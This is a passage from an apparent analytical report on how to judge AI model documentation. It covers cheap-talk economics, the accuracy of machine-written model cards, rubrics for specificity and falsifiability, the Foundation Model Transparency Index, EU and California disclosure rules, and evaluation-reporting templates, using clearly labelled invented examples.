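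| Readers penalise gaps | Unevenly, since many compare only a few popular models | Unevenly, since the coalition checks mainly for completeness |

A missing answer means different things in different fields. If a vendor doesn't describe the training data of a model it bought, a buyer learns little from the gap, because the vendor may not know what the data was. If the same vendor gives no error rate for its own product, the buyer has more reason to be suspicious, because the vendor could have measured the rate, or asked a customer to, and publishing it would reveal few secrets. Readers can also encourage disclosure by treating gaps more severely. Some companies disclosed more once a public index began to score them.

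### Vague talk when readers cannot check claims

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models the opposite case, in which one person knows something, a second must act on it, and the first can say anything without penalty because the second can't check. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel proved that cheap talk can carry some information if the two people's interests are close enough, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

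Suppose a tool's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the vendor knows the number. The buyer wants to rely on the tool exactly as much as its quality deserves. The vendor wants the buyer to rely on it 10 points more than that, but no further, because a customer who trusts the tool far too much will run into failures and cancel. If buyers believed exact numbers, a vendor with a quality of 50 would claim 60. Buyers would learn to subtract 10, vendors would add more to compensate, and buyers would no longer be able to infer quality from the numbers.

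Buyers can still trust two rough descriptions. Suppose vendors call a tool "basic" if its quality is below 30 and "strong" if it is above. Buyers who hear "basic" will assume the middle of that range, 15, and those who hear "strong" will assume 65. A vendor whose tool scores 25 would like buyers to assume 35. That is 20 points from 15 but 30 points from 65, so the vendor does better with the honest word, "basic". A vendor whose tool scores 35 would like buyers to assume 45, which is closer to 65, so "strong" is both the better choice and the honest one. When vendors want buyers to assume 10 extra points, no set of three or more descriptions stays honest. If they want 25 extra points or more, even two descriptions fail, and buyers should ignore what vendors say.

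This fits much of what vendors wrote on the FactSheet. Their claims about private tests were hard to check, and vendors generally want buyers to think better of a product than the facts justify. Buyers and vendors have closer interests on intended use, where vendors scored best. Neither gains much if a city that needs a tool to answer residents' questions buys one for permits, and a short demonstration would expose the mistake. Kuehnert and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that vendors see information about intended use as less risky to make public and more immediately useful to buyers. Both explanations predict the same pattern, and we can't tell from 39 forms which matters more.

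Real documents fall between the two economic models, because an author usually risks a penalty for a false statement even when nobody can check it immediately. A customer may sue, or a regulator may enforce a law such as SB 53. But authors can still write vague true statements, and rules against false ones may even encourage this, because a precise number is easier to prove wrong than "high accuracy".

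Required fields can make matters worse, because boilerplate hides a silence that a blank would have made obvious.

### What a filled field is worth when software can write it

Until recently, a long and detailed document at least showed that somebody had spent time on it, but language models now remove most of the work of writing one. Economists call such evidence of effort a costly signal. Readers can use it to tell careful people from careless ones if careful people find the effort easier or more worthwhile.

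*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures the effect in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects and write a proposal for each. Before language models were common, employers preferred proposals tailored to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers valued it much less. In a simulated market where proposals carry no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

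Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications submitted to the same site before and after it introduced an automatic writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

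Model cards differ from job applications because readers mostly want to learn about the model and only secondarily to judge its author. A machine-written card that reports the correct error rate is as useful as one written by a person. But readers who treat a full card as a sign of a careful developer lose that signal, because they can no longer assume that a page on ethics reflects any thought about ethics. An author who knows what earns points on an automated checklist can ask a model to write it. If readers respond as employers did, they will rely more on the developer's reputation, and an unknown developer who documents a model carefully will get less credit for it.

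Simpler kinds of automation were already common on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues found automatically generated cards on models that developers had trained further, not on compressed or merged ones, so the researchers suspect that particular software packages generate the cards. Such software usually leaves the fields on risks and intended uses for the developer to fill in, but a language model can write something there too.

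### How good machine-written cards are

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested how well a language model can document other models. They chose 48 popular models on Hugging Face with long English cards, removed the cards, and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each model's remaining text files and any paper about it. Gemini had to write a new card from these files, cite a source for each statement, and put "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer.

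A jury of language models then compared each section with the files it cited and found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, or 54%. The other 22 each had between one and three incorrect sections, out of more than 30. About 60% of the errors involved misreporting a source, often by getting a number wrong, and 23% were guesses. In some cases the sources conflicted. For example, the paper on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper describes audio input with 80 channels, while the settings file for the version in the study specifies 128.

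The 54% figure warrants some caution because no person checked the jury's verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and served on the jury. A card can also be correct but uninformative, since a section that reads "Insufficient information" contains little that could be wrong. The section for the main test results was empty in 20 of the 48 cards.

How much Gemini could write depended mostly on whether it had a paper, and 26 of the 48 models had one. When Toma and colleagues removed those papers and regenerated the 26 cards, 23 had no main test results and 18 had nothing on ethics. With all the files available, 15 of all 48 cards had nothing on ethics, but 22 of the 48 models never had a paper, so this comparison probably understates how much the papers help. Removing technical settings files made much less difference.

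A tool like this can therefore save readers a search when the facts already exist elsewhere. It would suit the cards in Bhat's survey that linked to a paper without summarising it. It would help much less with a model whose developer never wrote down the results.

Toma and colleagues also built a tool that rearranges an existing card to fit Mitchell's template. They instructed it to write "Not available" where the original had no answer. When they checked the output by hand, they found invented or misread information in 147 of 1,440 sections. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations had the most problems, in 15 of the 48 cards each. The tool often listed researchers, developers, businesses and educators as users when the original named only some of them or none. In ten cards, it pasted the template's description of the ethics section as if it were the answer. Both kinds of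 error would raise a card's completeness score.

In an earlier study, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between completeness and accuracy. They had people compare human-written cards for 50 models with cards generated by seven language models. The scores for each quality add up to 36, so they appear to be average ranks from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

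| Author of the card | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.92 | 6.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.28 | 6.56 |
| GPT-4 | 5.99 | 6.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.24 | 4.51 |

The human-written cards were the least complete but slightly more accurate than the best machine-written ones. Today's models are far more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes. An AI agent could also add information by running missing tests itself, whereas the systems in these studies only reworked text that people had already written.

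*AdaQE-CG* goes further and fills gaps with text from other models' cards. It first extracts what it can from a model's own paper and page. For fields that are still empty, it finds up to ten similar, well-documented models and combines information from their cards. It never borrows details such as the developer's name, but it assumes that similar models share intended uses and limitations, and that ethical considerations apply broadly. Two groups of graduate students compared its cards with reference cards that other students had checked and completed by hand. Both groups scored the reference cards highest on every quality, including usefulness, and AdaQE-CG's cards second on average.

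Borrowed limitations carry the same risk as copied ones, because further training can change how a model fails. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some adapted models were 21 times as likely to produce toxic content as the models they came from. A developer who borrowed the original model's warning about toxic content would fill the field with a plausible sentence, but readers would greatly underestimate the risk.

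## Scoring specificity

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned public companies against risk statements "that could apply to any company". The substitution test introduced earlier checks AI documentation for the same fault by moving a sentence into an unrelated model's card and seeing whether it still fits. The test is rough because many statements would fit some other models but not most, and reviewers need a way to grade those.

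### The substitution test as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the test. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a developer tested a model for bias. For any sentence in the card:

likelihood ratio = share of tested models whose cards contain the sentence ÷ share of untested models whose cards contain it

The reader multiplies the odds they would have given before reading by this ratio. If one developer in ten tests for bias, the starting odds are 1 to 9. If 95% of cards include "may contain biases" whether or not the developer tested, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The reader has learned nothing about whether the developer tested, even though the sentence is true and in the right field.

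Now suppose the card lists an error rate for each of several dialects, and that such lists appear in 30% of the cards for tested models and 0.5% of the cards for untested ones, where the developer copied or invented the figures. The lists are 60 times as common for tested models, so the odds that the developer tested this one rise from 1:9 to 60:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 87%.

These percentages are made up, and a reviewer can rarely get real ones because there is no list of which developers tested. But a reviewer can count how common a sentence is, which limits how informative it can be. Among 1,000 cards with the percentages above, 950 contain "may contain biases", and at most 100 of those come from developers who tested. Even if all 100 wrote the sentence, a reader who sees it can be at most 10.5% sure (100 ÷ 950) that the developer tested. A rare sentence can still be useless,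 though, such as one about Eastmere's deep commitment to its tenants, which will appear on only one card.

Leaving out a stock sentence can reveal more than including it. Suppose 10% of developers test their models, and 95% of those who do write "may contain biases", compared with 80% of those who don't. Finding the sentence raises the probability that a model was tested to about 12%, while not finding it lowers the probability to about 3%, because documentation for untested models is four times as likely to lack the sentence.

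A sentence has a different ratio for each question. If a card describes a model as Dutch, the reader can be nearly certain about its language but learns nothing about whether it can handle slang. The ratio also depends on the models being compared. "Dutch" rules out almost every model on a public hub, but none for a publisher choosing among five Dutch models. Reviewers therefore need to agree on the question and the comparison group before they score anything.

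### A three-level rubric

The Dutch example is one of the vague cards in the survey by Bhat and colleagues. Its developers described a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (a widely used language model design) without saying whether it suits news, social media or reviews, or whether it can handle spoken as well as written language. The researchers contrasted it with Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia specifies that the input is a colour image 960 pixels wide and 544 high, and lists conditions in which the model may fail, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden or cut off, and dark lighting.

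Both cards got a "yes" on the team's question about which inputs the model suits. A three-level rubric would give them different scores. Each level needs an anchor (a description of what earns that score) and an example for reviewers to compare against.

| Score | Anchor for "Which inputs does the model suit?" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, generic | The statement would be true of most models that do similar work. | "Supports a wide range of text-processing needs" (the empty RepairSort card) |
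| 1, partial | The statement rules out many models, but a reader with a particular input often can't tell whether the model suits it. | "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" |
| 2, specific | The statement sets limits that a reader can check an input against. | Images of 960 by 544 pixels; may fail on objects under 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden (PeopleNet) |

A reviewer can apply the anchors by imagining a user. For example, a shop owner might want to count customers with a ceiling camera that shows people at the far end of the shop only eight pixels wide. The owner can learn from Nvidia's card to expect mistakes there, and also in a queue where customers partly hide one another. A Dutch retailer who wants to sort customer reviews can't learn from the BERT card where to expect mistakes. They would have to try the model, find the paper behind it or ask its developers.

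The rubric's author still has to decide how to combine the scores of several statements on one topic. Nvidia's warning about dark lighting would earn only a 1 by itself, because it doesn't specify how dark, and a shop owner with dim lamps would have to guess. If a topic takes the score of its best statement, a developer can earn a 2 with one precise number and leave the rest vague. Averaging the scores is worse, because a developer loses points for adding a true but imprecise warning that would help readers. A fairer method is to split the topic into narrower questions, such as object size, visibility and lighting, and score the best answer to each.

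Blank fields should have their own mark instead of the 0 given to boilerplate, so that readers can tell the two apart. A score of 2 means only that a statement is specific, and the statement may still be false.

### Measures that programs can compute

Scoring by hand is slow, and several fields with similar problems have developed programs to do part of the work. Company risk statements have been the main testing ground in accounting. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used software that recognises names of people, places and organisations, as well as percentages, sums of money, times and dates. Their measure is a simple density:

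specificity = recognised items ÷ total words

They report that financial analysts assessed a company's underlying risk better when its statements scored higher for specificity. This is encouraging evidence that the score is valid, because it was tested against something other than the text itself. But the finding is a correlation, and companies that write specific statements may also be easier to analyse for other reasons.

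The measure would need changes before it could work on model cards. The sentence "Missed 36 of 400 urgent requests (9%)" has seven words and one recognised item, the percentage, so its density is 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14. The counts of 36 and 400 don't belong to any of the categories, and neither does "10 by 10 pixels". An imaginary company history might include the sentence "Founded in Eastmere in 2019, our team won a London award in 2024." It has two places and two dates in 13 words, so its density is 0.31, but it would not help a housing manager. Adding plain numbers and units to the list would let the measure count details like 36 and 400, but it would still give high scores to irrelevant places and dates.

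Specific details can also affect readers without informing them. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* describes controlled experiments that varied the names and quantities in risk statements. When a statement focused on the causes of a risk, more specific wording made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. An exact-sounding limitation in a model card might similarly reassure readers, whether or not the reassurance is justified.

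A second approach is to look for reused wording. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (2015), Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence broke annual reports into overlapping four-word phrases and identified the ones that many companies share. They then marked every sentence containing at least one such phrase and calculated the share of each report's words that were in marked sentences. This is close to an automated substitution test, since a phrase that appears in hundreds of documents fits all of them. It also catches partial copying, which a search for exact duplicates would miss.

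A developer can defeat a measure of shared four-word phrases by rewording. If a thousand developers each ask a language model for a fresh paragraph on fairness, the results may share few such phrases and still be interchangeable. Measured boilerplate would then fall although readers had gained nothing. The measure also penalises shared wording that carries information, such as the standard name of a test.

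Logan Lebanoff and Fei Liu, in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (2018), collected human judgments of which words and sentences in website privacy policies were vague, and trained models to predict them. Some of the models judged a word alone, and others used the words around it. Context matters for a word like "may", which is vague in "the model may make mistakes" but expresses a firm rule in "staff may not use the model to refuse repairs". If AI documentation were scored on its vague words, a developer could score well by deleting every hedge, even if the result was as uninformative as "Strong results across all categories". A developer who admitted to being unsure how often a model fails would score worse.

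The last approach trains a classifier on whole paragraphs. Julia Bingler and colleagues did this for corporate climate reports in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024). They fine-tuned ClimateBERT, a language model with extra training on climate texts, on paragraphs that people had labelled as specific or not. They measured the share of a company's climate commitments that was unspecific and treated it as a sign of cheap talk, the kind of uncheckable statement that Crawford and Sobel modelled.

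A classifier can assess a whole paragraph instead of counting one kind of word, but its accuracy measures only how often it agrees with its labellers. If they tended to call paragraphs with dates and targets specific, it will rate such paragraphs as specific even when the dates and targets are invented. It would also need new labels for model cards, because a paragraph about emissions goals has little in common with one about image sizes.

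| Measure | Uninformative text that could score well | Informative text that could score badly |
|---|---|---|
| Density of names, dates and percentages | "Our London team won an award in 2024." | "Fails on objects under 10 by 10 pixels." |
| Share of reused phrases | A newly worded promise of fairness | The standard name of a public test |
| Vague words | "Strong results across all categories." | "May miss some requests that mention gas." |
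| Trained classifier | Invented figures in a convincing style | A plain limit in terms its labellers never saw |

The surveys of public hubs described earlier used none of these measures, although Rao and colleagues' search for duplicate risk sections resembles a stricter version of the reused-phrase method. More recent studies of model cards have also relied on cruder features. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each model, including the length of its card and whether the card had links or code. They also read 18 popular cards and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. They acknowledged that their features could not distinguish cards with such sections from long cards on general matters, and suggested adding features for these sections, though the added features would still detect only whether a section exists.

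In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) collected almost 1.6 million documentation files from Hugging Face and measured how closely cards' headings and vocabulary matched the template in an earlier version of the US draft standard. One of their heading measures counts a card as compliant if a quarter of a single heading's length matches a heading in the template. They describe this as the lowest bar for compliance, but they present the wider method as a prototype for scoring documentation quality. The two RepairSort cards would tie on headings because they have the same nine. The empty card might score higher on vocabulary, since words like "performance" and "fairness" are more likely to appear in a general template than words about tenants and gas leaks.

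Used carefully, these programs could still save reviewers time. A reused phrase is good evidence that a sentence says little about any particular model, as the count of 950 cards showed. A program could set aside the most common sentences across a hub and leave reviewers to score the rest against the anchors. A high density of numbers is weaker evidence of specificity, and a reviewer would need to check what the numbers describe.

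### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index raised its bar

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to score companies' disclosures by hand. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that people adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Index, which gives each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model (data, labour and computing), the model itself, and how the company distributes it and monitors its use. Two researchers score each company separately, discuss and settle any differences, and let the company respond.

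Each indicator is worth one point or none, so its wording determines how specific a company must be. The required detail varied widely in the first two editions, in 2023 and 2024. A company had to give its energy use to at least one significant figure to earn that point, but it could earn the point for describing the market sectors its model affects even if the summary was vague or incomplete.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, concluded that earlier editions had awarded points for disclosures that weren't useful. Their example was a developer listing "text generation" as a capability of its language model, which is true of every language model. They rewrote many of the indicators.

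| Indicator | What earned a point in 2023 and 2024 | What earned a point in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one | A list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training |
| Whether outsiders can repeat the capability tests | Usually, results on standard public tests; a reason why outsiders couldn't repeat the tests could also be enough | Published code and prompts for repeating the tests |

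The new capabilities indicator works because a company has to report a choice it made and can't just describe what all language models do. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published test results for their models' capabilities, but only seven satisfied the new indicator, and only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts.

The team relaxed other requirements. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. They can also earn a point for information they don't have if they name the organisation that does, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy the training took. This seems fair to developers who depend on others, and it tells readers whom to ask. But it also means that a point doesn't always show that the company disclosed the information.

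### What the fall from 58 to 41 can show

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Most of the indicators and some of the companies changed in 2025, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies became much more secretive. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine were the same. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers. Five of them were missing in 2025, and four others joined.

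The published scores make it possible to separate the companies that stayed from those that came and went.

| Companies | Number | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored in both years | 9 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Scored only in 2024 | 5 | 62.6 | – |
| Scored only in 2025 | 4 | – | 21.5 |
| All companies | 14, then 13 | 57.9 | 40.7 |

For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by about 6 points. The rest of the 17-point drop comes from the change in membership. The five that left included the highest scorer of 2024, the group behind the code-writing model StarCoder, with 85 points. The four newcomers were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, and none scored above 32.

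Even the 6 points partly reflect stricter indicators, so they don't cleanly measure secrecy. Changes also varied widely by company. Seven of the nine companies lost points, including Mistral (37) and Meta (29), while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16. IBM reached 95, the highest score in the Index's history, so the new standard was demanding but possible to meet.

The team also changed how it gathered information. In 2024, all 14 developers wrote their own reports. In 2025, seven companies did so, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six with help from an AI agent. Those six averaged about half as many points as the seven that wrote their own. This is partly because a company can reveal facts that nobody outside could find, and probably also because companies unwilling to write a report are less open in general. Two of the nine returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, did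 not write their own reports in 2025.

Comparing a company's answers to the same question across years gives better evidence of a decline, and Wan and colleagues give several examples. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither company answered. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips of a named type, but for its newer model it gave the chip type and total hours of computing without the number of chips. However, the companies were usually describing newer models, which they may have had new reasons to protect.

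Yes-or-no scoring can also miss a loss of detail. In 2024, AI21 Labs listed its hardware as 768 chips of one kind and 2,048 of another. A year later, it described about 1,500 processors of three kinds and gave a rough split between two manufacturers. Wan and colleagues cite this as a change that made the answer less precise without affecting the score. A three-level rubric might have recorded the change if its anchors had distinguished exact counts from rounded totals.

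Answers became longer on average, partly because the researchers asked companies to write complete answers instead of pointing to other documents. For the first time, they also supplied an example answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of these examples. This made the answers easier to compare and more relevant to the indicators. For a risk indicator, IBM listed its model's scores for seven kinds of harm. Some of the extra length was boilerplate, though. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary, which did at least make it clear that the company had chosen not to answer.

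### How much companies disclose when someone asks

The 2024 edition also shows how much companies will add when reviewers press them. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked each company to report on all 100 indicators, scored the reports and discussed the results with the companies over several weeks. Each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Without these disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 44 instead of 58.

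Roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from newly disclosed information. AI21 Labs published the first model card for its flagship model during the process. Some of the new information was sensitive, such as the computing power and carbon emissions of training. Other additions were simple clarifications. Several companies gained points by explaining that they didn't use outside workers to create training data, a topic on which they had lost points for saying nothing.

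The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025, even with the stricter indicators. After seeing their first scores, companies revised or clarified their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. Some revisions corrected misunderstandings, so not every revision made an answer more specific.

These figures complicate the explanation that companies are vague to protect secrets. A company that supplies 16 missing answers within a few months must have had most of the information and decided that sharing it was acceptable. Before then, nobody had asked in enough detail or scored the answers. However, participation seems to depend on goodwill. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

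This dependence on dialogue also limits what readers can infer from a score about the original documents. The Index rates everything a company has disclosed by the end of the process, including the report it wrote for the researchers. A buyer who reads only the company's model card may learn much less. Wan and colleagues note that many companies publish a model card or technical report without essential facts about the model, and six of the 13 companies earned no points on basic model information.

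### Legal standards of detail

Laws that require disclosure also have to set a standard of detail, and legislators have mostly done so in general terms. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

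Whether a summary is "sufficiently" detailed depends on the question a reader needs it to answer. The question in the preamble is whether a company trained on the reader's work. In July 2025, the EU's AI Office turned the general phrase into a template that has separate entries for public datasets, licensed data, data scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, large providers must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. A major newspaper can probably learn from this list whether a company used its site, but the owner of a small blog probably can't, because the blog will fall outside the top 10% whether or not the company scraped it.

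The template requires much less detail about size. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. A provider that ticks the middle box has answered the question, but providers of models of very different scales would tick the same box. On the three-level rubric, the list of domains would score 2 for a large publisher's question, while the middle range would score 1 at best.

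California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train generative AI systems. It lists a dozen items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. Developers may give the number of data points in general ranges.

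The list of items makes it harder to skip a topic, but it doesn't prevent generic answers. An invented filing might read, "We used public web pages, licensed material and user data, amounting to trillions of tokens. Some of it is under copyright and some contains personal information. Collection is ongoing." These three sentences address about half of the items, but they would be true of many large chatbots, so a reader who applied the substitution test would reject them. Whether a regulator could reject them depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" must contain, which the phrase doesn't specify.

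The Index's 2025 results show where disclosure stood before either law had much effect. Wan and colleagues found that companies earned only 15% of the available points for disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter. Five of the 13 companies disclosed the size, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. The researchers finished scoring before the California law took effect and before August 2026, when the EU could first impose penalties. They expected the EU's summary requirement to raise scores in later editions and had aligned their data indicators with the categories in the EU's template.

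## Scoring falsifiability

A statement can be specific without being testable, like the sentence about Eastmere's deep commitment to its tenants. To score falsifiability, a reviewer has to work out what each statement claims and what result would contradict it.

### Splitting a paragraph into checkable claims

Toma and colleagues had their jury judge machine-written cards one section at a time, but a section can contain one testable claim among several vague ones. Falsifiability is easier to score statement by statement. Suppose the card for MailSort 2.1, an invented tool that forwards customers' emails to the right department of a shop, contains this paragraph:

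"MailSort 2.1 brings the power of AI to busy teams. It has high accuracy on customer emails and supports 12 languages. Staff should read reports of injuries themselves."

A reviewer can score it in five steps.

1. Split the text into single statements. The second sentence contains two, because MailSort could be accurate in English and useless in the other 11 languages.
2. Discard statements that assert nothing. "Brings the power of AI to busy teams" goes, since nobody could say what would be different if it were false.
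3. Set aside advice, aims and value judgements, such as the sentence about injuries. They need different treatment.
4. For each remaining claim, look for the model version, dataset, metric, value and test conditions, and for the result that would contradict it.
5. Give the claim 0 if no result could contradict it, 1 if some result could but a tester would have to guess part of the set-up, and 2 if a stranger could run the test and recognise a contradiction.

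| What the reviewer looks for | Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not given | MailSort 2.1 |
| Dataset | "Customer emails" | The 400 emails in the published "Harbour Shoes, March 2026" set |
| Metric | "Accuracy", undefined | Share of emails sent to the right department |
| Value | "High" | 90% (360 of 400) |
| Conditions | Not given | English only, default settings, one attempt per email |
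| Contradicting result | None | Below 85% on 400 comparable emails |

The original claim scores 0 and the rewritten one scores 2. "Supports 12 languages" scores 1. The claim would be false if MailSort rejected every email in one of the 12, but a tester who found many errors in that language couldn't tell whether there were enough to make it false.

### What a retest can show

Suppose another shoe shop tries MailSort 2.1 on 400 of its own English emails, and the tool sends 336 of them (84%) to the right department. That is 6 percentage points below the developer's result. Some of the gap could be luck, because each set of 400 emails happens to contain easier or harder ones. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary for this reason:

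standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

The gap is about 2.5 standard errors. If MailSort were equally accurate on both kinds of email, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. The retest counts against the claim, and its accuracy is also below the 85% that the developer named in advance. The retest isn't conclusive, because the second shop's customers may write less clearly. A rerun on the original 400 emails would remove that doubt, since the same model with the same settings should get almost exactly the same ones right.

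The number of emails matters as much as the percentage. With 50 emails in each test, the standard error would be about 6.7 points, and a gap of 6 points would be a difference of only three emails, too few to support much of a conclusion.

No retest could have counted against "high accuracy on customer emails", because the developer could call 84% high, and probably 75% too.

### Why version and conditions belong in the claim

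A model's name often doesn't identify which version someone tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while OpenAI's coding product kept the earlier version under the same name. OpenAI tells them apart by month of release. A tester who knew only the name could mistakenly use results from the August version to dispute a claim about the July one.

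Test conditions can change a score by more than a new model does. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark (a standard test). OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and scored its most common answer. For o3 it used eight attempts, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped this method and let the model use tools. The three scores are therefore not directly comparable.

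Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected more examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one of its models and 0.24 for the next, but the evaluation group METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Google DeepMind once raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. In each case, a reader would need to know the test conditions to tell whether a different result contradicts the published one.

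### EvalCards for three models

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a template, *EvalCards*, for reporting much of this information. For each ability, the developer names the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method, including whether the testers first showed the model worked examples. The researchers then tried to fill in the template for three models using public documents.

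They found 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 but couldn't establish the metric or the prompting method for any of them. They found 11 scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, six of them without a metric. In the release announcement, Alibaba said the model's training covered 119 languages but didn't make clear which ones it had tested. The researchers had to look up the languages in each benchmark and counted 63. On the rubric above, a claim that the model works well in one of the others would score 1 at best, because there is no published result to repeat.

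The documentation for the third model, OLMo 2, is more open but reports safety as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets. Anyone could rerun the tests and check that number, but it could hide a very low score on one dataset, since five scores of 95 and one of 8.6 would also average 80.6. Numerical claims therefore need to be split into their parts, just as claims in sentences do.

Dhar and colleagues also want developers to say where a reader can send a contradictory result, who will handle it and by when. They found no structured process for disputing published scores for any of the three models. These details are a useful addition to a falsifiability rubric because a refuted claim may otherwise stay in the card for years. They have not yet tested whether their format helps readers, and they list that as future work.

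### The four signals in Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards is a separate project with a similar name. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined several public databases into a tool that displays about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. A program attaches four signals to these results.

| Signal | How the program computes it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if any setting on a short list is missing | 96.5% of results flagged |
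| Reporting completeness | Averages the scores of 28 fields, each from 0 to 1 | Median of 10.7% per benchmark |
| Provenance | Records whether the developer, an outsider or both together reported the score, whether anyone else did, and which risks are linked to the benchmark | Only one party reported 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 51.9% of 181 groups with several organisations flagged |

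The list for reproducibility is short. It contains the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. Each counts as 1 if the database has it and 0 if not:

reproducibility gap = 1 − (temperature × maximum length)

One missing setting makes the product 0 and the gap 1. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the program also requires the software that ran the model, the test plan and the limits on the run. The plan and limits were missing every time. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' entries had none.

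The completeness figure needs more caution. A median of 10.7% means three of 28 fields were filled. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies benchmark descriptions, so most were bound to score badly. Some of the missing information and some of the missing settings may be in papers that nobody has imported.

Provenance and comparability come closest to showing whether claims have been tested. Most scores were reported by only one party, so there is usually no second result that could contradict them. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower rate, 7.2%, for all model and benchmark pairs that more than one party reported. The rates probably differ because many of those pairs have no shared metric to compare.

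The researchers acknowledge that a flat threshold of 5% also treats large and small tests alike. In a test with 30 questions, each is worth 3.3 points, so two answers that happen to change between runs will trigger the flag. In a test with 10,000 questions, a gap of 4 points means at least 400 answers changed, but the program won't flag it. A better rule would use the standard error, as in the MailSort retest.

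Reuel and colleagues set no grades or pass marks and leave readers to judge the gaps. None of their signals covers what result would contradict a claim. Their list of fields does include a link to a preregistration, a dated record of how testers planned to run and interpret a test. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks, but it is new, and few people may have known to fill it in.

### The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests

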